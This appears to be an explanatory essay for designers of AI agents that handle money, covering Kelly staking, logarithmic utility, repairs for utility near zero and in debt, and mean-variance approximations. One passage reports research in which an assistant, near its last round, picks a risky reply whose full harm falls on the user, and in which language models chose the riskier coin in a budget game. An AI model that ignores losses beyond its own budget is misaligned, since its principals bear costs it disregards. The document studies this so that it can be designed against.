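In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson made the same point with three investors who can buy a stock that turns each dollar into $4 or 25 cents with equal chances. Tom, who has square-root utility, invests everything. Dick, with log utility, invests half, and Harriet, with utility −1/W, invests two-ninths. If Dick persuades Tom or Harriet to copy him, that person's own expected utility falls, and playing more rounds never makes up for the loss.

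Samuelson objected that choosing whatever is most likely to come out ahead, instead of maximizing expected utility, can produce circular preferences. Thorp illustrates the problem with three dice. Die A has a 3 on every face, die B has four 4s and two 1s, and die C has two 5s and four 2s. B beats A with probability 2/3, C beats B with probability 5/9, and A beats C with probability 2/3. Thorp replies that no such circle can arise when each comparison is almost certain, which is true in the limit. After 100 tosses of the 60% coin, though, the chance of being ahead is still only 70%.

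A related defence is that Kelly stakes maximise the median outcome, or come close to doing so over a long run. Maximising the median is a poor general rule for handling risk, because the median is unaffected by how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. Kelly stakes look sensible partly because they also do well at other percentiles after enough bets. They can't be best at every percentile, since an agent that stakes everything ends up with the most money if it wins every bet.

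Ziemba grants that Samuelson's objections are correct as theory. Kelly stakes maximise expected utility only for log utility, and he says nobody should claim otherwise. He also shows how badly they can turn out. In a simulation of 700 bets, each with an edge of 14%, a Kelly bettor who started with $1,000 ended with a median of $17,269 over 1,000 runs. In 166 runs the bettor finished with more than $100,000, but 130 runs brought no profit and the worst left $18. (Halving every stake raised the worst result to $145, but only one run then passed $100,000.)

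He defends the rule on the practical ground that it has served investors and professional gamblers well over long sequences of favourable bets. He also draws on the economist Harry Markowitz, who argued that maximising expected log wealth becomes optimal in the long run if the investor's utility depends on the growth rate achieved, not on final wealth. This argument depends on a preference, though a coherent one. Thorp's defence also depends on what the investor wants. He recommends the rule to people who want to be almost sure of outgrowing the alternatives, or to reach a distant goal quickly, and says that it won't suit everyone.

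Samuelson is therefore right that growth theorems alone cannot justify a choice of utility function. They describe what a stake leads to, and a designer also needs to know that the principal wants that result. Samuelson's later essay *The backward art of investing money* restricts the rule to people whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. That is too strict in practice if it excludes a principal whose stated aim is long-run growth, since such a principal has good reason to act as if their utility were logarithmic.

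### Averages over time

Peters tries to derive logarithmic utility without starting from preferences. He argues that an expected value averages over many parallel copies of a gamble, whereas one person lives through the results one after another and can't share money with luckier copies of themselves.

Researchers who follow this approach often use the example of a fair coin that raises wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth rises by 5% per toss, but one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so someone who bets all their wealth each time loses about 5% per toss over time. But if they bet only a quarter of their wealth on each toss, a head and a tail multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, and after 1,000 tosses the typical player is about 500 times richer.

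Peters's time-average growth rate is mathematically the same as the expected change in log wealth, so his rule recommends the same stakes as Bernoulli's. He regards his approach as better because it doesn't let the agent choose its utility function. An agent that can choose Cramer's square-root utility can justify far riskier stakes, as in the example of the 60% coin.

The argument still leaves open the choice of what to average. Peters chooses the growth rate because, when stakes grow with wealth, it settles to a stable average over many tosses, while the dollar gain per toss doesn't. But this stability doesn't show that a principal should care only about the growth rate. An agent with utility −1/W can accept every step of the calculation and still prefer a smaller stake than the one that maximizes growth. The argument also relies on an endless series of bets, and it is unclear which series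 a single, unusual decision belongs to.

There is some evidence that people treat compounding gambles differently from additive ones. In an experiment by Meder and colleagues (*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, 2021), participants' choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth, and roughly linear utility when gambles added or subtracted fixed sums. This supports the theory as a description of those participants, but it can't establish what an agent should do for a principal with other preferences.

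### The logarithm as a means to an end

An intermediate view is that a principal whose utility is not ultimately logarithmic can still have good reason to value money logarithmically today, because of what the money can earn later.

Suppose a principal needs $10,000 by a deadline and has no use for any other amount. The agent has two even-money bets left, each with a 60% chance of winning. With $2,500 it must win both, so its chance of success is 36%. With $5,000 it can stake everything once, for a 60% chance. With $7,500 it can stake $2,500 on the first bet and, if it loses, stake the remaining $5,000 on the second, so its chance is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%.

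The first $2,500 therefore adds 36 percentage points, the next two $2,500 increments add 24 each, and the last adds 16. The principal's final goal is all or nothing, yet money has diminishing value along the way. Breiman solved this kind of game for any number of coin tosses and proved that, as the number grows, the chance of reaching the target with Kelly stakes approaches the best possible chance.

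Wanting to reach a distant target quickly leads even more directly to the logarithm. If the agent uses Kelly stakes on the 60% coin, the expected wait from wealth W to $1 million is roughly

ln(1,000,000/W) / 0.0201 bets

Each halving of W adds about 34 bets. If the principal minds every extra bet equally, the value of having W now is linear in ln W, even though the principal cares only about time.

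This doesn't work for every final goal. If the utility of final wealth W is −1/W or √W, the value of current wealth keeps that shape no matter how many independent bets of this kind remain. Samuelson's counterexamples depend on this property. A designer should ask what the money is ultimately for before assuming that many future bets make log utility appropriate.

Real agents also make a limited number of bets. In *A resource theory of gambling*, Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025) work out how a gambler should bet to maximize the chance of reaching a chosen growth rate by the end of a finite series. Higher targets are less likely to be reached. They show that the resulting strategies match those of agents with constant relative risk aversion, including the Kelly bettor. A principal who finds it hard to express risk aversion as a number could instead say how likely the plan must be to succeed,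 and the designer could derive a utility function from that.

### Which budgets compound

Kelly wrote that his theory applies outside gambling only if the agent can reinvest its profits and vary how much it commits. He gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar each week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, rather than maximize the expected logarithm of his wealth.

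Lynn's bettor starts with $100 and makes 300 bets on the 60% coin. A fixed stake of $1 gives an expected profit of $60, while a stake of 20% of current wealth gives a median final wealth of about $42,000. A designer can therefore ask whether a gain on one decision lets the agent commit more to the next.

| Task | Does the money compound? | Does the growth argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading an account and leaving the profits in it | Yes | Yes, if good opportunities keep coming |
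| Reselling goods and using the proceeds to buy more stock | Yes, until demand limits the order size | Yes, up to that limit |
| Placing advertisements from a fixed monthly budget | No, if sales revenue goes elsewhere in the firm | Not to the monthly budget |
| Buying one machine or hiring one contractor | No | No |

A limit on the size of each deal can turn a compounding task into an additive one. If an agent can stake at most $500 on the 60% coin, the limit restricts its bets once its wealth passes $2,500. After that, its expected gain stays at $100 per bet however rich it becomes, so the theorems about exponential growth no longer describe its choices.

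Additive deals can still be worth taking in large numbers, but for other reasons. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson argued that someone who would refuse a bet at every level of wealth they might reach during a series of such bets should also refuse the series. An agent with log utility would accept a single toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750 at any wealth above $3,000, so the agent of a wealthy principal would also accept a hundred such tosses. Ross (1999) showed more generally that accepting long sequences of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite usual.

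For a one-off purchase, the growth argument does not justify applying ln W to the agent's budget. If the firm reinvests its profits, the purchase may be a small part of a much longer series of gains and losses, but that series compounds in the firm's total wealth. This is another reason to define W as the firm's total wealth. If the firm pays out its profits, the case for ln W depends on the owners' preferences.

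## What goes wrong near zero and in debt, and how to repair it

Logarithmic utility suits an agent that can choose the size of its stake. A Kelly bettor with any chance of losing keeps some money back, so its wealth never reaches zero. But many deals come in only one size, and some can cost more than the agent has. To evaluate these deals, the agent needs utilities for very low wealth and for debt. The logarithm falls without bound as wealth approaches zero and is undefined at zero and below.

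Each time wealth falls to a tenth of its former level, ln W falls by 2.303, whether the drop is from $10,000 to $1,000 or from ten cents to one cent. ln W goes to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, and it is undefined when wealth is negative.

### A dollar or a cent

Suppose an agent with $10,000 can take a deal with a 99.9% chance of gaining $100 and a 0.1% chance of losing nearly everything. The expected gain is about $89.90. If the loss would leave x dollars, the agent accepts when

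0.999·ln 10,100 + 0.001·ln x > ln 10,000

If $1 would be left, the certainty equivalent of the deal is about $10,007.30, so the agent accepts. If one cent would be left, the certainty equivalent is about $9,961.32, so the agent refuses. The decision changes when about $0.48 would be left.

The two versions differ by 99 cents in an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand. This changes the expected payoff by about a tenth of a cent, but it changes the agent's valuation by $46. A principal who has just lost $9,999 is unlikely to care much about losing the last dollar too.

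If losing a bet would leave the agent with nothing, the bet's expected utility is minus infinity and the agent must refuse it, even if the gain is a billion dollars and the chance of loss is one in a trillion. Refusing the bet however small the chance of loss violates the continuity axiom.

Assigning ruin a utility of minus infinity can leave the agent unable to choose. Banks fail and thieves empty accounts, so almost every option, including doing nothing, carries some chance of total loss. An agent that took all these chances into account would give almost every option an expected utility of minus infinity and could not rank those options. It can choose between them only if its model leaves out remote disasters, and its decisions then depend on which disasters the modeler happened to include.

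A programmer might stop the resulting errors by replacing ln W with ln(max(W, 0.01)), which treats any wealth below one cent as one cent. Whether the agent accepts the deal then depends on the floor. It refuses a 0.1% chance of total loss when the floor is one cent but accepts it when the floor is $1. The floor also makes the agent treat a debt of $500,000 as no worse than an empty account.

Economists sometimes want the infinite penalty. In *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (2026), a household's utility falls to minus infinity as its consumption approaches zero, which guarantees that its best plan keeps consumption above zero. The proof also assumes that the household's labour income never falls below a positive amount, so it can always afford to consume something. This assumption fails for an agent with a budget and no other income.

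The penalty can also act as a ban on borrowing. *On Merton's Optimal Portfolio Problem with Sporadic Bankruptcy for Isoelastic Utility* (Kopeliovich, Pokojovy and Bernatska, 2024) studies an investor with constant relative risk aversion who can buy a stock that might suddenly lose all its value. Under the best strategy, the investor never borrows to buy the stock. If she put in $10,000 of her own money and $2,000 of borrowed money, she would owe $2,000 after a collapse, and the utility function is undefined for negative wealth.

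Applying the utility function to the principal's total wealth, rather than the agent's budget, removes much of the problem. If the agent's $10,000 belongs to a firm with $1 million, losing all of it leaves the firm with $990,000, and the deal is worth about $89.85 under log utility. The designer still needs a repair if the agent manages everything the principal owns, or if it can sign contracts that cost more than the principal owns.

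### Four repairs

The simplest repair adds a constant c to wealth:

u = ln(W + c)

Economists call this form generalized logarithmic utility. *The Strong Case for the Generalized Logarithmic Utility Model* (Rubinstein, 1976) argues for it as the leading model of financial markets. The constant c can be read as the most a bank will lend the principal, in dollars. The principal then runs out of money at W = −c, so the veto applies there instead of at zero.

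With c = $1,000, the agent accepts the deal even if the loss leaves nothing, and values it at about $73. It refuses only if the loss would leave the principal owing more than about $998.70. The constant also makes the agent take more risk at every level of wealth, because absolute risk aversion falls from 1/W to 1/(W + c). On the 60% coin from the previous section, the agent stakes 20% of W + c, which is $2,200 when it has $10,000.

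This is reasonable if the credit line exists. If c is only a number that stops the program from failing, the agent counts money that nobody will lend. With $250, it would stake 20% of $1,250, which is its entire $250, and face a 40% chance of ruin on one toss. Under ln W, it would stake $50.

Another repair leaves the logarithm alone above some threshold m and continues it below as a straight line:

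u = ln m + (W − m)/m for W < m

The line meets the curve at m with the same slope, 1/m, so utility has no jump or kink there. At zero, the line equals ln m − 1. For an agent with wealth W above m, ruin therefore lowers utility by 1 + ln(W/m), and the designer sets the size of that loss by choosing m.

With m = $1,000, ruin lowers the utility of an agent with $10,000 by about 3.30 units. The agent would accept up to about a 0.30% chance of total loss in return for an otherwise certain gain of $100. With m = $10, it would accept up to about 0.13%. Dividing m by 100 reduces the accepted risk by a factor of less than three because the logarithm changes slowly. A principal can judge these percentages more easily than m itself.

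Below m, the agent is risk-neutral over small gambles, but it starts to gamble heavily before its wealth falls that far. If it is offered the 60% coin once, it stakes 20% of its wealth when it has at least $1,250, half at $1,000, and everything at $750 or less.

A quadratic continuation keeps some caution below the threshold:

u = ln m + (W − m)/m − (W − m)²/(2m²) for W < m

Its slope and second derivative both match those of the logarithm at m, so risk aversion doesn't drop suddenly when the agent crosses the threshold. Absolute risk aversion below m is 1/(2m − W). It is 1/m at the threshold, half that at zero, and a third of it when the principal owes m dollars. The agent becomes bolder as the debt grows but never takes a fair or unfavourable bet. (Quadratic utility eventually turns downwards as wealth rises, but here the turn would come at 2m, where the agent is already using the logarithm.)

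The inverse hyperbolic sine covers all levels of wealth with one formula:

u = ln(W/m + √(W²/m² + 1))

For wealth well above m, this is almost ln W plus a constant. It equals zero when W is zero and is defined for any debt. But the function is antisymmetric, so the utility of owing $5,000 is the negative of the utility of owning $5,000. The curve is concave above zero and convex below it, which makes an agent in debt seek risk.

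For example, suppose the principal owes $5,000 and m is $1,000. The agent is offered a bet that would clear the debt if it wins $5,000 and double the debt if it loses $5,000. The agent takes the bet at a 23% chance of winning, even though the bet loses $2,700 on average.

Chen, Pelsser and Vellekoop developed a family of curves that corrects this. The SAHARA functions in *Modeling Non-Monotone Risk Aversion Using SAHARA Utility Functions* (2011) have absolute risk aversion

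A(W) = α/√(β² + W²)

if the threshold is at zero wealth. Risk aversion is highest at the threshold and falls on both sides of it, but it is always positive. With α = 1, the utility function is half the logarithm of W + √(W² + β²), which is an inverse hyperbolic sine apart from a constant, plus the correction

W·(√(W² + β²) − W)/(2β²)

At high wealth, the correction is almost constant, so the agent behaves as if it had log utility. Deep in debt, the correction makes utility fall roughly with the square of the debt.

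The table applies each curve to the deal, with c, m and β all set to $1,000. The middle column gives the largest debt the agent would risk as the 0.1% outcome in return for the $100. The last column gives the wealth at or below which an agent that can't borrow stakes everything on a single toss of the 60% coin.

| Utility function | Value of the deal if everything is lost | Largest debt risked | Stakes everything at or below |
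|---|---|---|---|
| ln W | Refuses | None | Never |
| Shifted logarithm | $73 | $999 | $250 |
| Straight line | $67 | $6,638 | $750 |
| Quadratic | $62 | $2,034 | $333 |
| Inverse hyperbolic sine | $70 | $493,000 | $559 |
| SAHARA, α = 1 | $65 | $1,540 | $208 |

The repairs give similar answers on the original deal, so testing them on that deal alone would not reveal much. Their answers differ greatly when the agent can end up in debt. With the inverse hyperbolic sine, the agent accepts the deal even when a 0.1% chance of owing $493,000 lowers its average value to minus $403. This rules the function out for an agent that can run up debts.

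Even the concave curves permit large favourable bets in debt. Chen and colleagues calculated how much a SAHARA investor should hold in a risky asset whose average return is above the safe rate. The amount depends on the size of wealth, not its sign, so an investor who owes $50,000 should hold as much as one who owns $50,000. This follows from assuming that the investor can keep borrowing. A designer who doesn't want the agent to trade its way out of debt needs to limit borrowing separately.

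### Why no curve does everything

No utility curve can be defined for every amount of debt, stay above some lowest value and always keep the agent averse to risk. A designer might want such a curve because the infinite penalty at zero seems excessive.

Let u be increasing and concave on the whole number line, and take any two amounts a < b. The line joining the curve at a and b has the slope

s = (u(b) − u(a))/(b − a)

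This is positive because u is increasing. A concave curve is at least as steep further left, so for every W below a,

u(W) ≤ u(a) − s·(a − W)

The right-hand side falls without limit as W goes to minus infinity, so u does too.

If debt is unlimited but the penalty for it is capped, the utility curve must be convex somewhere. In that range, the agent prefers some gamble to a sure amount equal to the gamble's average. This is true however high the cap is, as long as it is finite. Capping the value of gains doesn't cause this problem, because a concave curve can level off as wealth grows.

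Each repair has a drawback. The shifted logarithm is undefined for debts of c or more. With the straight line and the quadratic, the penalty for debt grows without limit. The floor in ln(max(W, 0.01)) removes risk aversion when W is below 0.01.

Limiting the debt is usually best, if the agent's contracts allow it. If a hard limit keeps the principal's debt below $2,000, the utility curve only has to cover wealth above −$2,000. The quadratic with m = $1,000 is finite and concave down to that limit.

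*Utilities bounded below* (Muraviev and Rogers, 2013) limits the penalty instead. Muraviev and Rogers doubt that utility should fall without limit, and ask whether a man who eats one crumb of bread a day is much worse off than a man who eats two. In their model, someone reviews an investor's finances at random times. If the investor is bankrupt at a review, he goes to jail, which has a large but finite negative value.

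A very wealthy investor in this model behaves almost as standard theory recommends. As his wealth becomes negative, he gradually gives up hope of becoming solvent again and takes as much as he can before the next review, because more debt no longer adds to the punishment. An agent with a bounded penalty and access to credit would have the same incentive.

### Limited liability

Bankruptcy law similarly limits how much people and companies can lose. Suppose the law lets a debtor keep $1,000 however much she owes, and she has log utility over what she keeps. She can take a bet that is equally likely to win $20,000 or lose $30,000, for an average loss of $5,000.

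If she has $10,000, she ends up with $30,000 or $1,000. The certainty equivalent is about $5,477, so she refuses. If she has $2,000, she ends up with $22,000 or $1,000, with a certainty equivalent of about $4,690, so she accepts. The bet is just as bad as before, but her creditors now bear most of the loss. If she loses, she owes them $29,000 that she cannot pay.

In 1776, Adam Smith thought that joint stock companies drew in people who would never have risked their fortunes in a private partnership, because shareholders could lose no more than their shares. *Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) generalizes this idea to a decision-maker who sees how a gamble turns out and can then take a fallback instead. If the outcome has utility v and the fallback has utility k, she receives the larger of the two. The fallback may be random, and may not be available.

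They prove that a fallback never makes her more risk-averse, and may make her less so. If she would choose a gamble over a sure amount without the fallback, she would still choose it with the fallback, and she may accept other gambles too. Other kinds of uncertainty have no such consistent effect. For instance, if her income is also at risk, she may become more or less willing to gamble.

The floor in ln(max(W, 0.01)) works the same way, except that no real fallback exists. The programmer has accidentally given the agent limited liability, and the principal pays for the losses the agent ignores.

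Curello and colleagues also show that a person's choices reveal only a lower limit on her underlying risk aversion, because an unseen fallback may explain some of her willingness to take risks. A utility function fitted to the past decisions of managers who could leave after a failure, or of a firm that could declare bankruptcy, may therefore be too risk-tolerant for a principal who has to pay every debt.

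Making an agent risk-averse about spending does not prevent the problem. *Optimal Consumption and Investment Policies Allowing Consumption Constraints and Bankruptcy* models a consumer whose utility from spending is strictly concave. Her risky investment has the same average return as her safe one, so risk aversion alone gives her no reason to hold it. But when the model includes bankruptcy or welfare payments, her utility of wealth can be convex over some ranges of wealth, and there she may prefer the risky investment.

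Bank traders can be in a similar position. *Rogue traders versus value at risk and expected shortfall* considers a trader who cares about his own pay but not about how much the bank loses after it defaults. The paper examines limits based on value at risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small chosen probability, and on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. It argues that an effective limit can instead use a second, concave utility function. The equivalent for a spending agent is to test each plan against a concave utility function of the principal's full wealth, including debts that the agent would never have to pay.

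### Agents that stop when the money runs out

Ruin also ends the agent's work, so the agent loses any money it would have earned later. *Bankruptcy And Expected Utility Maximization* (1992) studies this loss in the case of a gambler who must weigh short-term utility against the chance to keep playing.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an AI agent with this problem. The agent starts with a budget and has a fixed number of rounds in which to earn as much as it can on average. Each reward raises or lowers the budget. When the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop, and any loss beyond what it had left doesn't count against it. With a budget of b, a reward of R therefore counts as

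max(−b, R)

The stopping rule changes this agent's preferences even though nobody has told it to avoid or seek risk. The cap on losses makes gambles more attractive, while the loss of future rewards makes them less attractive.

With a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the highest average reward. The budget needed for this shrinks as the end approaches, because fewer rounds remain in which to run out. An agent with little money and many rounds left can become very cautious, choosing the action that gives it the best chance of surviving even if another earns more on average. Near the end, an agent with little money has few future rewards to protect, so it can chase possible gains and ignore the size of possible losses.

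One of the paper's examples is an assistant whose budget is its user's goodwill. It has three possible replies:

- Asking for more detail always adds 1 point.
- A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 points and a 10% chance of costing 20, for an average of 7.
- A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 points and a 5% chance of costing 100, for an average of 4.5.

The moderate answer is best on average. But if the assistant has 10 points and one round left, it can lose only 10, whichever answer goes wrong. The moderate answer is then worth 8 to the assistant and the detailed one 9, so the assistant gives the detailed answer, even though the user would suffer the full harm of a very bad reply.

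An example shows how much money this can cost the principal. The agent starts with $1 and plays three rounds. In each round it chooses between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. If it always chooses silver, it ends with $4.

If debts don't count, the agent does best to start with gold. Working backwards from the last round, this gives an expected final budget of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. But if the principal has to pay what the agent loses beyond its budget, the same strategy leaves an average of only $1.25. With ten rounds to play, the agent would start with silver, because if it went broke at once it would miss too many later rounds.

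Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models from 2025 or earlier on this game. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI o3) chose gold first when told to compute for as long as they needed. They chose silver when told to limit their reasoning, as did the two models without a reasoning mode. In the ten-round game, all five chose silver. The researchers present the test as an illustration rather than statistical evidence. The prompt also told the models to maximise expected returns, so choosing gold may show only that a model correctly worked out the rule's consequences.

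To repair this, the principal has to raise the reward for safe outcomes. Increasing the penalty for a disastrous outcome doesn't work, because the agent already ignores any loss beyond its budget. In the assistant's last round, the repair means adding more than 8 points to the reward for asking for more detail. It is guaranteed to work only if some action shares no outcomes with the dangerous one. If every action can lead to the disaster, no change to the rewards can rule it out.

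The principal can also make the agent plan further ahead, which gives it more to lose by stopping. The agent needs fewer extra rounds if the safe action improves its chance of survival by more. In one set of computed strategies, it abandoned the risky action once its planning horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. But with a long horizon, an agent with a small budget can become too cautious instead. The model also assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities and manages only one resource.

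A designer who writes the utility function directly can fix this more simply by counting the principal's whole loss, including debts that remain after the agent stops. The assistant then gives the moderate answer, and the agent with the coins chooses silver every time. Counting the whole loss requires a utility function with sensible values below zero, which the concave repairs provide.

The designer should also count lost future earnings. Suppose the agent with $10,000 would have earned the principal another $4,800 over the next two years, and the principal has no other wealth. The 0.1% outcome in the original deal is then equivalent to a wealth of −$4,800. With m = $1,000, the deal is still worth about $18 under the straight line, so the agent accepts. Under the quadratic, the same outcome reduces utility by about 25 units, and the agent refuses.

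## When a decision is small enough to treat money as linear

Most of an agent's decisions put only a small share of the principal's wealth at stake. Over a short enough range, any smooth utility curve is almost a straight line, so for these decisions the agent can compare expected dollars and ignore risk. (The straight line that repairs the logarithm below a wealth threshold has a different purpose, because it replaces the curve instead of approximating it.)

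The main advantage of treating money as linear is that an agent doesn't need to know W. It also doesn't need to know what the firm's other agents are doing, provided that their decisions don't share a risk. The gain in speed is small, because a program can compute a logarithm almost instantly.

### The first two terms of the series

Suppose a decision changes wealth by d dollars, and let x = d/W be the change as a share of wealth. Then ln(W + d) = ln W + ln(1 + x), and if x is between −1 and 1,

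ln(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − x⁴/4 + …

If the agent keeps only the first term, it ranks options by the average of x. Since W is the same for every option, this is equivalent to ranking them by expected dollars, so the agent is risk-neutral.

The second term subtracts half the average of x², which penalises spread. With μ as the expected gain in dollars and σ² as its variance, the certainty equivalent of the gamble is a gain of approximately

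μ − σ²/(2W)

The penalty is Pratt's approximate risk premium, with absolute risk aversion equal to 1/W. Economists call this kind of rule a mean–variance rule because it uses only the mean and the variance.

An agent with logarithmic utility has $10,000 and faces equal chances of gaining $300 or losing $200. The expected gain is $50. Each outcome is $250 from that average, so the variance is 62,500. Dividing the variance by twice the agent's wealth gives a risk penalty of about $3.12, so the approximate value of the gamble is $46.88. The exact value is √(10,300 × 9,800) − 10,000, or $46.89.

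If the relevant wealth is a firm's $1 million, the penalty falls to 3 cents. Even for the agent with $10,000, a small error in the odds matters more than the penalty, because raising the chance of winning from 50% to 51% adds $5 to the expected gain.

### Choosing a threshold

The table shows the risk premium under log utility for an even gamble that adds or removes the same share of wealth.

| Share of wealth gained or lost | Exact risk premium, as a share of wealth | Mean–variance estimate | Exact premium for an agent with $10,000 |
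|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.005% | $0.50 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% | $50.13 |
| 50% | 13.4% | 12.5% | $1,340 |

The risk premium grows roughly with the square of the stake, so a gamble ten times as large has a premium about a hundred times as large. A convenient rule is therefore to treat money as linear when no possible outcome would change the agent's wealth base by more than 1%.

Treating money as linear costs an agent at most the risk premium on the option it chooses. A risk-neutral agent chooses differently from a log agent only when the option with the higher expected value also has the higher premium, and the premiums differ by more than the expected values do. The most it can lose per decision is therefore about 50 cents for an agent with $10,000, and about $50 for a firm with $1 million, whose threshold is $10,000.

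For stakes between 1% and 10% of wealth, the mean–variance rule is accurate enough for most purposes. Above 10%, the agent should compute the utilities exactly. An agent that treats money as linear will bet everything when it can choose the size of its stake, so it also needs a cap on those stakes.

Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, reports tests in which he and Haim Levy compared average log utility with a mean–variance approximation to it. The correlation between the two was 0.997 across the annual returns of 149 investment companies. It fell to 0.880 for 97 individual stocks, whose returns vary more, but rose to 0.995 when they used monthly returns and to 0.998 for annual returns on portfolios of five or six stocks. Shorter periods and diversification both keep changes in wealth small, which makes the approximation more accurate. Markowitz also cites evidence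 that the approximation can do poorly for investors who borrow heavily.

Keeping a third term in the approximation makes little difference to the mix of assets a diversified investor buys. Whelan (2026) tested this on a century of monthly US returns in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*. For an investor with a relative risk aversion of 1 choosing between stocks and bonds, the third term raised total risky investment by about 14%, but the share in stocks rose only from 40.2% to 41.6%. According to the textbook chapter *Utility based portfolios*, errors in the estimated means and variances are about ten times as large as any benefit from a more refined approximation.

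### Gains larger than the agent's wealth

The quadratic utility x − x²/2, where x is the gain as a fraction of the budget, rises until x = 1 and then falls. An agent that uses it with a $10,000 budget therefore prefers a gain of $10,000 to any larger one. It gives a gain of $20,000 the same utility as no gain, and a gain of $30,000 the same utility as losing the whole budget.

The mean–variance rule can also make an agent refuse a free chance to win money. If someone offers this agent a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $25,000, the expected gain is $250 and the variance penalty is about $309. Under the rule, the ticket is worth minus $59, so the agent turns it down. Under ln W, it is worth about $126.

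The series converges to the true value only for gains no larger than the agent's current wealth, so adding terms doesn't help with larger gains. For a gain of twice the agent's wealth, the first five partial sums are 2, 0, 2.67, −1.33 and 5.07, while the true value is ln 3, or about 1.10. *Expected utility approximation and portfolio optimisation* (2020) proves a related result for a standard model of a stock market, where a longer polynomial doesn't necessarily approximate expected utility better.

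### Small decisions that share a cause

Suppose the agent with $10,000 can place orders that each gain $100 or lose $90 with equal chances, depending on which way an exchange rate moves. No outcome exceeds 1% of its wealth. The expected gain is $5 and the risk penalty is 45 cents, so one order is worth about $4.55.

Fifty such orders in 50 unrelated currencies are together worth about $227, which is the $250 expected gain minus a $23 risk penalty. If they all depend on the same exchange rate, the agent faces equal chances of gaining $5,000 or losing $4,500, and the certainty equivalent is a loss of $917. In this case, the expected gain is proportional to the number of orders, but the penalty grows with the square of that number. The agent should place about six orders, and placing twelve is worse than placing none.

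Even weak correlations between decisions matter when there are many decisions. If every pair of orders has a correlation of 0.1, the total penalty rises from $23 to about $133, because 50 orders form 1,225 pairs and each pair adds to the variance.

The 1% threshold therefore has to apply to the total of all open positions that could lose money for the same reason. An agent that tests each order separately would find all 50 below the threshold. Deciding which positions to group takes judgement, since orders from different suppliers may still depend on the same shipping route or forecast.

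### Rare large losses

Now suppose the agent with $10,000 can take a contract that has a 99.9% chance of earning $20 and a 0.1% chance of losing $9,900. The expected gain is $10.08. The standard deviation is about $314, or 3% of wealth, so the risk can look modest. Under the mean–variance rule, subtracting the $4.92 penalty leaves a value of $5.16, so the agent accepts.

Exact log utility gives the contract a certainty equivalent of minus $26, so the agent should refuse it. The two-term approximation estimates that the large loss lowers utility by 1.48, but the true fall is 4.61. The refusal doesn't depend on how steep the logarithm is near zero, because the contract is still worth about minus $12 with the straight-line repair below $1,000.

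This is why the threshold uses the largest possible change in wealth rather than the average or the standard deviation. Eisenhauer (2012), in *Accuracy of Risk Aversion Approximations*, likewise found that the error in Pratt's approximation depends on how lopsided the outcomes are, as well as the size of the risk and the shape of the utility curve.

Markowitz is more optimistic. He found that some mean–variance approximations to expected log utility did well even on twentieth-century German and Japanese stock returns, which include extreme falls. But a national stock market is diversified, while a single contract can wipe out almost all of an agent's budget in one step. An agent that judges contracts by their mean and variance would accept many that could do this.

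### Rabin's calibration theorem

If the utility curve is almost straight over small changes, an agent should accept most small favourable bets. Take a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100. A log agent accepts when

(W + 110)(W − 100) > W²

which simplifies to W > 1,100. It refuses only if its wealth is $1,100 or less. With $10,000, it values the bet at about $4.45.

Many people turn down bets like this one, and the usual explanation is that they are risk-averse. Rabin (2000) showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that if someone maximises expected utility, has a concave utility function and refuses this bet at every level of wealth, she must also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss for any prize, even a billion dollars.

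The proof adds up the most that a prize could be worth to her and the least that the loss could cost. Let r be the utility she would lose with her last $100. Since she refuses the bet, winning $110 adds at most r. The top $100 of that gain is worth at most 10/11 of the whole $110, because the curve is concave. If she were $110 richer, she would still refuse the bet, so the next $110 would be worth no more than that top $100, or at most (10/11)·r. Repeating the argument shows that each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before. The total for an unlimited prize is at most

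r·(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r

Losses grow in the other direction. The first $100 costs r and the second costs at least r. If she had already lost $200, she would still refuse the bet, so losing another $100 must cost at least as much as winning $110 would add. Dollars are worth at least as much to her at this lower wealth, so that $110 is worth at least 1.1r, and the third $100 costs at least this much. The minimum cost per $100 rises by another 10% after each further $200. Losing $1,000 therefore costs at least

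2r·(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) = 12.2r

This is more than 11r, so no prize is large enough.

### Who refuses at every level of wealth?

The theorem is valid, but its premise is very strong. Collins (2019), in *What can we infer about someone who rejects a 50:50 bet to …*, points out that the least risk-averse curve that satisfies this premise has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Its utility levels off as wealth grows, so huge prizes add little. An agent whose CARA function is just risk-averse enough to refuse the bet would not risk more than about $763 on a coin toss for any prize. At a wealth of $290,000, this function has a relative risk aversion of about 263, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility.

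Refusing a bet over a range of wealth implies a minimum level of risk aversion. In *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006) object that the paradoxes appear only when this level is far from those that researchers have measured. On their view, the absurd conclusions come from assuming that people refuse the bet over the whole range, not from expected utility.

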